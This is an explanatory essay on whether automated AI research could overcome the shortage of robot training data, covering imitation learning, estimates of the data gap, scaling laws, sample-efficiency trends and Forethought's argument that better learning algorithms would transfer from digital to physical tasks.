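# Whether automated AI research could overcome data scarcity in robot learning

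## How robots are trained and what automated AI research means

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which machines learn their movements from data. In older methods, an engineer programmed the movements. The data are mostly recordings of physical tasks, and they are scarce. No one has a collection comparable to the text that companies used to train ChatGPT and other language models. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and they might overcome the shortage through software, either by inventing methods that learn from less data or by producing substitutes for the missing recordings.

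### From camera image to joint movement

A two-armed robot that folds shirts has cameras, often mounted on its body, and sensors that measure the angle of each joint. The images and joint readings at each moment make up the state. A program called the policy, usually a neural network, takes in the state and outputs the next action, such as the angles to which the joints should move. The robotics researcher Vedder writes this as π(s) → a in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, where s is the state and a is the action. The motors carry out the action, which moves the shirt, and the policy computes the next action from new images and joint readings. One attempt at folding the shirt from beginning to end is called a rollout, whether or not it succeeds.

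No engineer can write rules for every way a shirt might lie, so the policy has to come from examples. The commonest way to get them is teleoperation: a person works a set of controls that move the robot's arms and folds the shirt by remote control, while a computer records the state and the movements. One such recording is a demonstration. As Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains, training then takes a moment from the recording, has the network predict the next action, compares the prediction with what the person's controls had the robot do, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. In its simplest form the procedure looks for the policy that minimises the average of

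‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

over all recorded moments t, where sₜ is the state at that moment and aₜ the action in the recording. This is imitation learning, and the plain version of it goes by the name of behavioural cloning.

At ten records a second, a one-minute shirt fold yields 600 pairs of state and action. Because all 600 involve the same shirt on the same table, they provide less information than their number suggests. Teleoperated demonstrations do have the advantage of containing only movements that the robot's arms can make.

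A well-known weakness of copying is that errors build up. The policy's first small error puts the cloth in a position slightly different from any in the demonstrations, which makes the next prediction a little worse. One remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in which engineers let the policy run, a person supplies the right movement where it goes wrong, and the corrections are added to the training data. Vedder thinks it untenable to have people do this for every new task until the robot is reliable. He compares these robots to early chatbots, which also learned by imitation and gave confident wrong answers. He says this was partly because learning only by observing doesn't push a model to learn what causes what.

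Reinforcement learning supplies that pressure. The policy makes many rollouts, each rollout earns a score (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. For the shirt, the reward might be 1 for a neat fold and 0 for anything else. No one has to show the robot how to move, as long as someone or something can judge the result. According to Vedder, companies now use most of their computing power for training language models on this method. It works well for language models because a rollout on a mathematics problem is just generated text, and a program can check the answer. A rollout with a real shirt occupies a robot for a minute or so, and then someone or something has to crumple the shirt again. Vedder considers making reinforcement learning work for robots the last large research problem in the field, and he expects the solution to involve simulators.

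Many recent policies start from a model that has already learned from images and text. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is such a model trained further on robot data until it can output movements. Google researchers built the first, RT-2, in 2023. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how they trained a language model that could process images on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 took in a written request and a camera image and output numbers giving the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the arm.

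Pictures and text from the web already contain a good deal about what a sleeve is and what a folded shirt looks like, so demonstrations of shirt folding only need to teach the movement. In SayCan, an earlier Google system from 2022, a language model could break "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, but it could not direct the arm that picked the rag up. Williams reports that generating the movements turned out to be the harder part for many tasks. RT-2 could generate movements, but only slowly. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued one to three commands a second, which is too slow for much handling of objects, especially catching a slipping hem.

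### Why text was ready-made and robot data was not

Language models also begin with imitation learning. During training, the model receives part of a text and predicts what comes next, and the actual next words are the right answer. A single passage provides many exercises because it can be cut off at many points. No one had to produce the text for training, because people had already written it for their own reasons and it was on the internet.

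Potter reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the largest models now train on tens of trillions. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of accessible text of decent quality at about 300 trillion tokens. Much of the raw web is useless for training, so developers had to clean it. In one case that Vedder cites, removing menus, cookie notices and repeated passages cut a web scrape from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. Cleaning existing text still takes much less work than producing new data. Vedder cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who called the web the "fossil fuel" of model training, and adds that robotics has no comparable supply of data.

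Text that people write can train a language model because it is the kind of output the model has to produce. When a person folds a shirt, however, the joint angles, grip and small corrections go unrecorded. A video captures some of this, but it shows a human hand and contains no motor commands for a robot's gripper. Written instructions for folding shirts are abundant, but they contain no joint angles.

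So roboticists have to make their own data, and collecting it by teleoperation is slow. Potter notes that each hour of recording takes a real robot and a person to steer it, and that some companies run halls full of people who do nothing else. He adds that operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, so their recordings make poor examples of delicate handling. He believes, with some caution, that only a fraction of what operators record is useful for training. No public collection of robot recordings is anywhere near the size of the text collections.

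### Automated AI research and how far it has come

Much of AI research is done on a computer. A researcher thinks of a change to a training method, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems propose, run and judge experiments aimed at improving AI systems, with little human work. If the experiments succeed, they produce a better AI system, which can then do the next round of research better or faster.

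The most extreme form of that loop is recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. According to the essay, this has not happened and is not inevitable. By then, Claude could carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. In one standing test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

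A more open-ended trial concerned the AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not fully hold for models of the size that Anthropic sells.

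Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to track how much of the company's research and development AI performs. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni (2026) reported for Reuters that Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and that AI had some part in more than 90% of it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas that Anthropic measured. The estimate is Anthropic's own and relies on ratings by its own models. It could also overstate Claude's contribution to progress, since the tasks that people keep may be the ones that matter most.

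One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, which spent about eleven weeks between August and October examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimated speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers cannot test the estimate themselves because Anthropic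 redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Together, the figures indicate that AI is already helping to develop AI, with people still involved. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told it of signs that this might come soon. The qualifier "well-specified tasks" matters a good deal for robotics. A computer can time a piece of code or mark a test by itself, thousands of times a day. Chan and Huamani note METR's warning that the acceleration might be confined to work that a program or a language model can grade. A camera and a model could perhaps judge whether a shirt is well folded, but a robot has to fold it first.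 AI systems can still help with robotics research. Williams expects roboticists to use general-purpose models to write simulated environments and generate training data.

### The question

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, connects automated AI research to physical tasks in its essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The essay responds to the objection that AI could not automate most jobs without millions of recorded examples of each, which would take years or decades to collect. It argues that AI systems inside a data centre would first become extremely good at AI research, then use that skill to replace today's data-hungry methods with one that needs about as little data as a person does, or less. According to the essay, this method would also work for physical tasks, and collecting the little data it still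 needed would take a few months.

The question is whether a loop of automated AI research, run mainly on computers, could teach robots to act competently in the physical world without a very large stock of recordings from real robots.

"Mainly" allows for some physical testing. Forethought assumes that the AI systems would have some real-world tasks to check their methods on. A few laboratories with robots would be consistent with that assumption, but a research loop that needed thousands of robots to run for months after every new idea would not. "Competent" means that the robot does ordinary manual work about as dependably as a practised person, including with shirts and tables it has not handled before, so a video of one successful fold is weak evidence of competence. "Very large" means something like the millions of examples per job in the objection, compared with the modest number a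 person learns from.

Automated research could overcome data scarcity in two ways. It might raise sample efficiency, so that a policy reaches a given level of skill from less data. Or it might make surrogate data, such as simulation or video of people working, good enough to replace recordings from the robot itself. The two can also be combined, by training a policy mostly on surrogate data and then on a small set of real demonstrations.

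Whether manufacturers can build robots in large numbers is a separate question, because it depends on motors, hands, batteries and factories, while a policy is a file that anyone can copy at almost no cost. A company could solve the learning problem and still lack a gripper that lasts a year in a laundry, or it could ship a million robots that fold badly. Whether firms would buy the robots is also a separate question, which depends on prices, wages, safety rules and how much supervision the robots need. Both questions are relevant here only because robots can record what they do at work, so a large fleet would ease the data shortage. The data would arrive only as fast as robots were built and sold, and collecting it would leave open whether research on computers could have made the recordings unnecessary.

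## What the shortage of robot data is and how large it is

Forethought separates shortages of robot data into quantity, quality and coverage. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Data falls short in quantity when a developer has too few examples of a kind already in the collection, such as 200 recordings of T-shirt folds when the policy needs 20,000. It falls short in quality when the recordings show the right skill done badly. For example, an operator who cannot feel the cloth may pinch at it three times before gripping it, and the policy learns to fumble too. Data falls short in coverage when the skill is missing altogether, so a policy cannot learn to button a cuff from any number of T-shirt folds.

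Better labels can improve the quality of robot data without more recording. Many open demonstrations have only one instruction for a whole job, such as "unpack the box". In *FineART*, Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) released 40,543 recorded attempts at tasks with a separate label for each step, such as cutting the box open and unfolding the flaps. They warn that more data alone will not be enough for robotics.

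### The 100,000-year estimate

The best-known estimate of how much robot data is missing comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial by Goldberg (2025) in *Science Robotics*. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had produced in under a year. At that rate, collecting a dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

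Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, credits the conversion to a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence but does not list the inputs. The conversion is easy to reconstruct from three figures. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, and an adult reads roughly 240 words a minute.

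- 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words
- 11 trillion words ÷ 240 a minute ≈ 47 billion minutes, or 780 million hours
- 780 million hours ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 89,000 years

This assumes that the reader never sleeps. Goldberg also counts images, so his round figure is reasonable. His figure for robots is also about right. *π0*, the first general-purpose policy from Physical Intelligence, used more than 10,000 hours of recordings, according to *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025). Those recordings would take a little over a year to play without a break.

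### What companies had collected by late 2026

The robot figure in that comparison was soon out of date. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours (31 years) of robot data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had passed half a million hours, about what you would expect at that rate. Xiaomi (2026) trained a policy on 100,000 hours. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics announced a model pretrained on more than a million hours of egocentric video, and it is aiming for ten million.

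Some of the large collections are open to anyone. The chipmaker NVIDIA holds a million hours of human demonstrations and released 100,000 of them in November 2026, according to O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026). Build AI expanded its free collection of first-person video from 10,000 hours to about a million in five months, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*.

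Most of these hours are recordings of people. Generalist pretrained its models on data from cheap devices that people wear while they work, and used no robot data at that stage. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come from hand-held grippers, which people operate so that the recorded movements suit a robot's hand. Xiaomi reports a little over 7,200 hours of recordings from its own robots in real homes. *LDA-1B* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembles a research collection of over 30,000 hours from many sources, including about 8,000 hours from real robots.

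| Collection | Who or what moved | Hours | Times larger: 780 million hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, July 2026, robot part | Robots | 7,200 | 108,000 |
| *π0*, Physical Intelligence | Robots | 10,000 | 78,000 |
| Xiaomi, July 2026, main part | People with hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 7,800 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | People with wearable devices | 270,000 | 2,900 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | People with wearable devices | 500,000 | 1,600 |
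| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | People on video | 1,000,000 | 780 |

The gap is about 800-fold if recordings of people count and about 100,000-fold if they don't. Goldberg had in mind video paired with a robot's own motor commands, and these published collections of that kind are no larger than the one he described. Human recordings are surrogate data, and O'Shei notes that they lack the joint torques and touch readings that a particular robot would record.

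Covering many jobs could require far more data than any of these totals. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could wear cameras and record their screens, which would give AI 300 years of experience of that job within four months. At ordinary working hours, that is roughly 700,000 hours per job, more than Generalist had for all tasks combined in April 2026. Forethought thinks this would be feasible if the whole world cooperated, but is less sure that companies would hand over the data.

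### Whether reading time is a fair measure

The number of tokens in an hour of robot video depends on how one counts them. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton assumes ten frames a second and one useful token per frame, because successive frames are nearly identical. That makes 36,000 tokens an hour, in the same range as the roughly 19,000 that a person reads in an hour at 240 words a minute. But he points out that each image really takes up at least hundreds of tokens, and that he is assuming the rest are useless.

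The size of the gap depends heavily on how many tokens each frame counts as. At one token per frame, Generalist's half a million hours amount to 18 billion tokens, about 800 times fewer than Llama 3's 15 trillion. At 100 tokens per frame, they amount to 1.8 trillion, about 8 times fewer. No one knows which count is closer to the truth. A policy might learn a lot from a frame in which a sleeve slips from the gripper and almost nothing from the 50 frames before it.

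Paxton also shows how quickly an estimate in robot-years shrinks once there is more than one robot. His target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's Llama 2. One robot running nonstop would need a little over 6,300 years, which he raises to 70,000 to allow for idle time and useless footage. He then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, and gets 0.7 years. He calls this "made-up math" and thinks it would be a billion-dollar project. The weakest step is dividing by ten twice, which assumes that robots learn different things from simulation and video. Paxton concedes that both may miss the same hard part, the contact between gripper and object.

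It is also unclear why a robot should need as much data as a language model. Llama 3's training text includes law, chemistry and gossip in many languages, and a robot that folds laundry needs little of that. GPT-3 was already capable after training on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 16 million hours to read. Generalist's collection would have to be about 30 times as large to match that. Children learn manual skills within a few years of waking life, so learning them cannot in principle require as much data as the web contains.

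Recent results suggest that pretraining on a large, general collection of data greatly reduces the data needed for each new task. Generalist's April model averaged 99% success on a set of simple tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, with about one hour of robot data for each. The same kind of network without pretraining averaged 19%. Xiaomi's policy succeeded 75% of the time on four new tasks, including loading laundry, with under ten hours of demonstrations per task, and 85% of the time with under 40 hours. In August 2026, a later model described in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* completed short, simple tasks 59% of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds.

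The companies ran these tests themselves and chose the tasks. On a set of tasks proposed by an outsider, Physical Intelligence reports 52% success, using under nine hours of data for most tasks, and says its policies were often inconsistent. The results are still evidence that not every job needs its own web-sized dataset, but they don't show how large the shared dataset must be before a robot can do ordinary manual work reliably.

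### Goldberg's remedy and the case for data

Goldberg wants robots to gather data while doing paid work, instead of people recording 100,000 years of teleoperation. To make the robots reliable enough for customers, he would combine learned policies with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning programs based on geometry and physics and divided into modules that an engineer can test and repair one at a time. One module might calculate the joint angles that bring a gripper to a given point, and another might plan a path around obstacles. A robot would start with a narrow job, and its recordings would be used to improve the policy, which could then be used for a similar job.

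His main examples are Waymo's robot taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps out. In four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. That is far more than the one-year dataset in his comparison, but it covers only package handling. The remedy also depends on fleet size. Ambi recorded an average of 5.5 years of data per calendar year, and at that rate it would take about 16,000 years to reach the text figure. A fleet of 10,000 robots working without a break would need nine years, but the robots would have to do varied work, and Goldberg acknowledges that general-purpose robots that could do it do not exist yet.

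*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in the same journal, presents a debate on the wider question. Goldberg moderated the debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Rus said the equations of physics work only in controlled settings, and nobody can write equations for a task like folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

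Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling worried about safety, because a system that no one understands may work for a while and then suddenly fail. Billard argued that robotics, unlike language, has scarce real-world data and endlessly varied tasks, so collecting data without structure would produce brittle machines. Park wanted to build known principles of motion and force into the learning system. Animesh Garg favoured combining models and data.

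The two sides disagree less than the title of the debate suggests. Goldberg expects learning from data to win eventually and disagrees mainly about when. Park's proposal is partly a way to need less data, since a policy with the laws of motion built in does not have to learn them from recordings. Paxton argues for data in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, but gives much of the credit to cheaper collection. A complete four-armed kit for recording demonstrations now costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single research arm when he was a student.

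### How error falls with more data

Better methods and more data can be put on one scale. Generalist pretrained its model on different amounts of data, trained each version further on the same 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far the predicted movements were from the recorded ones. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. Now suppose that a new method is k times as sample-efficient, so that it learns from D recordings what the old method learned from kD. Its error is then

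L_new(D) = L(kD) = (D_c / kD)^α

which is exactly the error of the old method with k times the data. An AI system that found a method with k = 10 would have done as much for Generalist as another 4.5 million hours of recording.

The returns diminish in either case. Generalist gives no value for the exponent α, but if it were 0.1, doubling the data would reduce the error by 7%, and 3,000 times the data would reduce it by 55%. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), a review of 327 papers, found that power laws fit best, though most studies had too few data points to estimate the exponent precisely. A lower prediction error matters only if the robot then succeeds more often. Xiaomi found that success on real robots in unfamiliar surroundings kept rising with pretraining data. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that Dyna's score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53% when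 the amount of human video increased a thousandfold.

Treating better methods as equivalent to more data has limits. It assumes that k is constant, but a method that helps with 100 hours of data may add little at a million hours. It also considers only the quantity of data, and Generalist found that quality and diversity mattered more. A better method might let a robot learn to button a cuff from only five recordings, but someone would still have to make them.

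### How long better methods would take to close the gap

Generalist's 270,000 hours in 2025 were about 1/3,000 of the text figure. Closing that gap through sample efficiency alone would require doubling it about 11.6 times (log₂ 3,000). The GPT-3 target is easier to reach. It is about 30 times the size of the April 2026 collection, so it would require about five doublings.

| Assumed time for sample efficiency to double | 3,000-fold gap | 30-fold gap |
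|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 23 years | 10 years |
| 12 months | 12 years | 5 years |
| 6 months | 6 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 month | 1 year | 5 months |

Growth in data shortens these times, because its doublings add to those from better methods. If data and better methods each contributed one doubling a year, the larger gap would close in about six years. A strong loop of automated research would have to reach a pace like the one in the one-month row and keep it up for a year.

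No one has measured how fast data efficiency is improving for robots in the physical world. The nearest measurement comes from simulated tasks. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defined sample efficiency as the inverse of the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score, and measured it from published training curves. Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. On tasks with simulated bodies, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the algorithm received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it received images.

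At those rates a 3,000-fold gain would take between 4 and 23 years, but there are reasons not to apply them to robots. Simulated samples are nearly free, and the largest amount of experience used per Atari game grew 450-fold in about five years. Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress in scores to this extra experience. Efficiency gains were also uneven: there was little improvement in 2016, and by the time of the study no one had beaten the best Atari efficiency result from 2018.

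The trends for robots are faster and more recent, but they measure task success. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) compares 44 policies and finds that a policy released 8.5 months after another has, on average, twice the odds of success, and that progress has sped up sharply since June 2026. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) estimates that the best models' average task score doubled every 54 days between July and October. A policy can improve this way because its makers gave it more data, so k can't be inferred from either figure. Forethought finds it unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has risen even for language models.

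Generalist reports that in some tests its April 2026 model matched its November 2025 model with a tenth of the task-specific data. If that were a trend, data efficiency would be doubling every six weeks. But the company also nearly doubled its pretraining data over those five months and used more computing power, so better methods account for an unknown part of the improvement.

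## The argument that better learning algorithms would be enough

If sample efficiency keeps doubling at anything like the rates measured so far, better methods will take years to close the gap in robot data. Forethought expects a break with those rates. Its essay of 8 September 2026 supposes a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems inside a data centre improve AI software so fast that many years of progress take about one, while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Only afterwards would AI learn the jobs of the wider economy. Applied to robots, the argument has four premises:

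1. Automated research can make learning far more sample-efficient, until AI needs about as little data as a person or less.
2. Learning algorithms that AI systems develop on digital tasks also work on physical tasks.
3. People can gather the real-world data that such an algorithm still needs within months.
4. AI systems can test candidate algorithms without long physical trials.

Efficiency and data collection can partly substitute for each other, so if learning becomes only ten times as efficient, people can record more data. Premise 2 has no such substitute, because an algorithm that works only on digital tasks doesn't improve robot learning. For premise 4, the essay mostly assumes that a few real-world tasks would be enough to check new methods. Whether they would be depends on how many robot trials it takes to tell a better method from a worse one.

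### How much more efficient learning could become

Premise 1 requires a large improvement, because Forethought estimates that today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. The essay names four ways to close that gap. The first is better algorithms for training a network from scratch. The second is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. This already takes far less data than training, but Forethought expects that models would have to keep their working notes as internal numbers instead of words before they could learn a whole job this way. The third is for AI systems to turn a little real data into a lot of synthetic data, which the essay counts as sample efficiency because only the real data are scarce. The fourth is for AI systems to search in parallel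 for a replacement for current deep learning.

Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, because past gains in training efficiency are unclear. The well-known estimates of "algorithmic progress" don't help much, because they are about computing power, and a method can reduce the computing needed without reducing the data needed. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's best guess is that this compute falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

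Much of the saving may come from the data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data has mattered far more than most of the algorithmic improvements of recent years. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests a version of this claim by training small language models on combinations of each year's public training recipe and public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the computing needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The models were tiny by current standards, so recipes that help mainly at large scale would have shown little benefit.

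The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that automated researchers could speed up this kind of data work too, since they can train models on different selections of text and see which does best. That is a fair point about text, but comparing models trained to do laundry also requires having a robot physically fold shirts.

Experiments aimed directly at data efficiency are more encouraging. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computing. The standard recipe stopped improving because large models start to memorise text when they go over it many times. Part of the remedy was to increase weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. For the largest models, the best setting was 30 times the usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.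 By extrapolation, they estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. In a test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that, after a few weeks of work, it could match with 100 million tokens what had previously taken a billion.

Robotics looks like a good place to try this, since robot companies are short of recordings and can buy computing. A large ensemble would be too slow to catch a slipping hem, but Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. AI systems are also already good at adjusting settings to improve a score that a computer can calculate. A tenfold gain is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, and Generalist's collection would need five to match GPT-3's training text.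 But both experiments used small amounts of text, and robot policies may not benefit as much.

It is a long way from tenfold to 100,000-fold. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) considers whether bigger models could get there. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a language model's error is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. Parameters and data have separate terms, so an infinitely large model removes only the middle one. If the original model divided its computing optimally between size and data, the infinite model reaches the same error with

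(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

times less data. With the published exponents, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, that comes to about 8.5. Patel puts it at roughly ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve altogether.

The rest of the gap would have to come from the other routes, and there is no track record for estimating how long an automated search for a new paradigm would take. People show that efficient learning is possible, although the blogger Dynomight doubts that AI developers can simply copy how people do it. However, robots may not need the full 100,000-fold improvement. Measured in hours of data, a 30-fold to 3,000-fold improvement would close the gaps in robot data, so the algorithms in premise 1 could fall well short of human efficiency and still matter a great deal.

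### From digital tasks to physical ones

Premise 2 depends on the difference between a learning algorithm and the network it trains. Training can be written as

π = A(D)

where D is a set of demonstrations, A is the learning algorithm and π is the policy that comes out. A policy trained on T-shirt folds will be useless at buttoning cuffs. The same algorithm can still produce a buttoning policy if someone supplies demonstrations of buttoning. A consists of things like the design of the network, the error that training minimises and the rule for adjusting the parameters, and none of these is about T-shirts. So when sceptics object that neural networks generalise badly, Forethought agrees with them. Its argument needs only A to carry over.

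In-context learning blurs this distinction, because the trained network itself does the learning while its parameters stay fixed. Forethought acknowledges this in-between case in a footnote, and imagines parameters that hold a general method of learning instead of particular skills. But that method would come from training on digital tasks, so it could also suffer from the poor generalisation of trained networks.

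The essay supports premise 2 with three cases. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, mastered chess and Go with the same algorithm, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. The Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, was first used for text and now also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, but people can also use it to study string theory.

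All three are successes, but reinforcement learning also offers less successful examples. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* says that moving an algorithm from video games to robotics takes substantial effort, expertise and computing to readjust its settings. The paper presents a more general algorithm, Dreamer, as a remedy, so the difficulty may be temporary. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison of self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours. Self-driving followed a similar path of development but took decades, because safety and practical limits slowed every round of learning.

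The cases also provide little evidence about data efficiency, which robots need. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, which required only computing power. Google researchers successfully applied the Transformer to images in 2020, but it did worse than older designs of similar size until they trained it on a much larger collection. Human learning is the best of the three examples because people do learn from little data. However, it transferred from physical tasks to abstract ones, and Forethought's argument requires transfer from abstract tasks to physical ones.

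A closer test would be an algorithm that an AI system had discovered. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes one, though it solves least-squares problems (fitting a formula to data) and does not train networks. It beat all the alternatives on problems of other sizes and degrees of numerical difficulty. But the search had used a single accuracy target, an error of 10⁻⁴, and the algorithm had adapted to that target. It worked for looser targets but failed at 10⁻⁶.

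Digital tasks share several features that manual work lacks. A coding agent can spend a minute on its next step and restore a file it has damaged. A robot holding a wet glass has a fraction of a second to respond to a slip that it may be able to detect only by touch, and it cannot undo the damage if the glass breaks. These differences would most hinder methods that depend on repetition. Patel notes that language models make hundreds to thousands of rollouts on each practice problem.

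*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves one such difference, between copying discrete actions, such as words, and copying continuous ones, such as joint angles. Small errors build up over a task of H steps in both cases. With discrete actions, they grow at most polynomially in H, meaning as H² or some other fixed power, but with continuous actions they can grow exponentially. For the 600 steps of a one-minute shirt fold, H² is 360,000, whereas an error that grew by 5% at each step would end up about 5 trillion times as large, and the fold would fail long before that.

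The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. It holds even if the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. Roughly, the same demonstrations fit two different systems, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other.

Roboticists already had ways round this. In action chunking, a policy carries out several actions before using new observations. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them into an action. The proof does not apply to either method, and both did better than plain behavioural cloning when Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system designed to be hard. If the system is inherently unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm, demonstrations alone may not be enough for any algorithm. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior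 Cloning* (2025) pairs chunking with demonstrations that explore more situations, which requires new recordings.

The proof does not refute premise 2, however. The simulations ran on a computer, so an AI system could have discovered chunking there.

Forethought also expects AI companies to aim for transfer, which evolution never did. They would develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or government IT systems, add a few physical tasks, and keep the methods that transferred. This plan is sensible if the digital tasks include simulated bodies that move continuously. A set of only software and board games could miss the features that make manual work hard.

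A general algorithm would probably help robots somewhat, as the Transformer has. But the essay gives no reason to expect that a thousandfold gain on code would be as large on laundry.

### A thousand people for four months

Forethought would supply the remaining data by having 1,000 people in each job wear head cameras for four months. Its figure of 300 years of experience is right in calendar time, since 4,000 months is 333 years. But people work less than a quarter of the hours in a year:

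1,000 people × 17.3 weeks × 40 hours ≈ 690,000 hours ≈ 79 years of continuous recording

The essay's figure works if a year of experience means a year in a job, as it does on a CV. But it is about four times too high for comparison with robot datasets, which are measured in hours.

Even 79 years is about 330 times what a trainee sees in a first year at work. Across 1,000 occupations, the scheme would take a million people and yield 690 million hours, close to the 780 million hours a person would need to read Llama 3's training text. If the world did this, the amount of data would no longer be the main problem.

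A bigger worry is that the recordings leave out force. A head camera shows a hand tightening a jar lid but does not record how hard it grips or turns. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) imagines an AI company that builds its own factories and pays workers to wear motion sensors as well as cameras. The sensors would record the hand's path but not its force. The workers would also need gloves that measure pressure, or the robot would have to learn how much force to use by practising.

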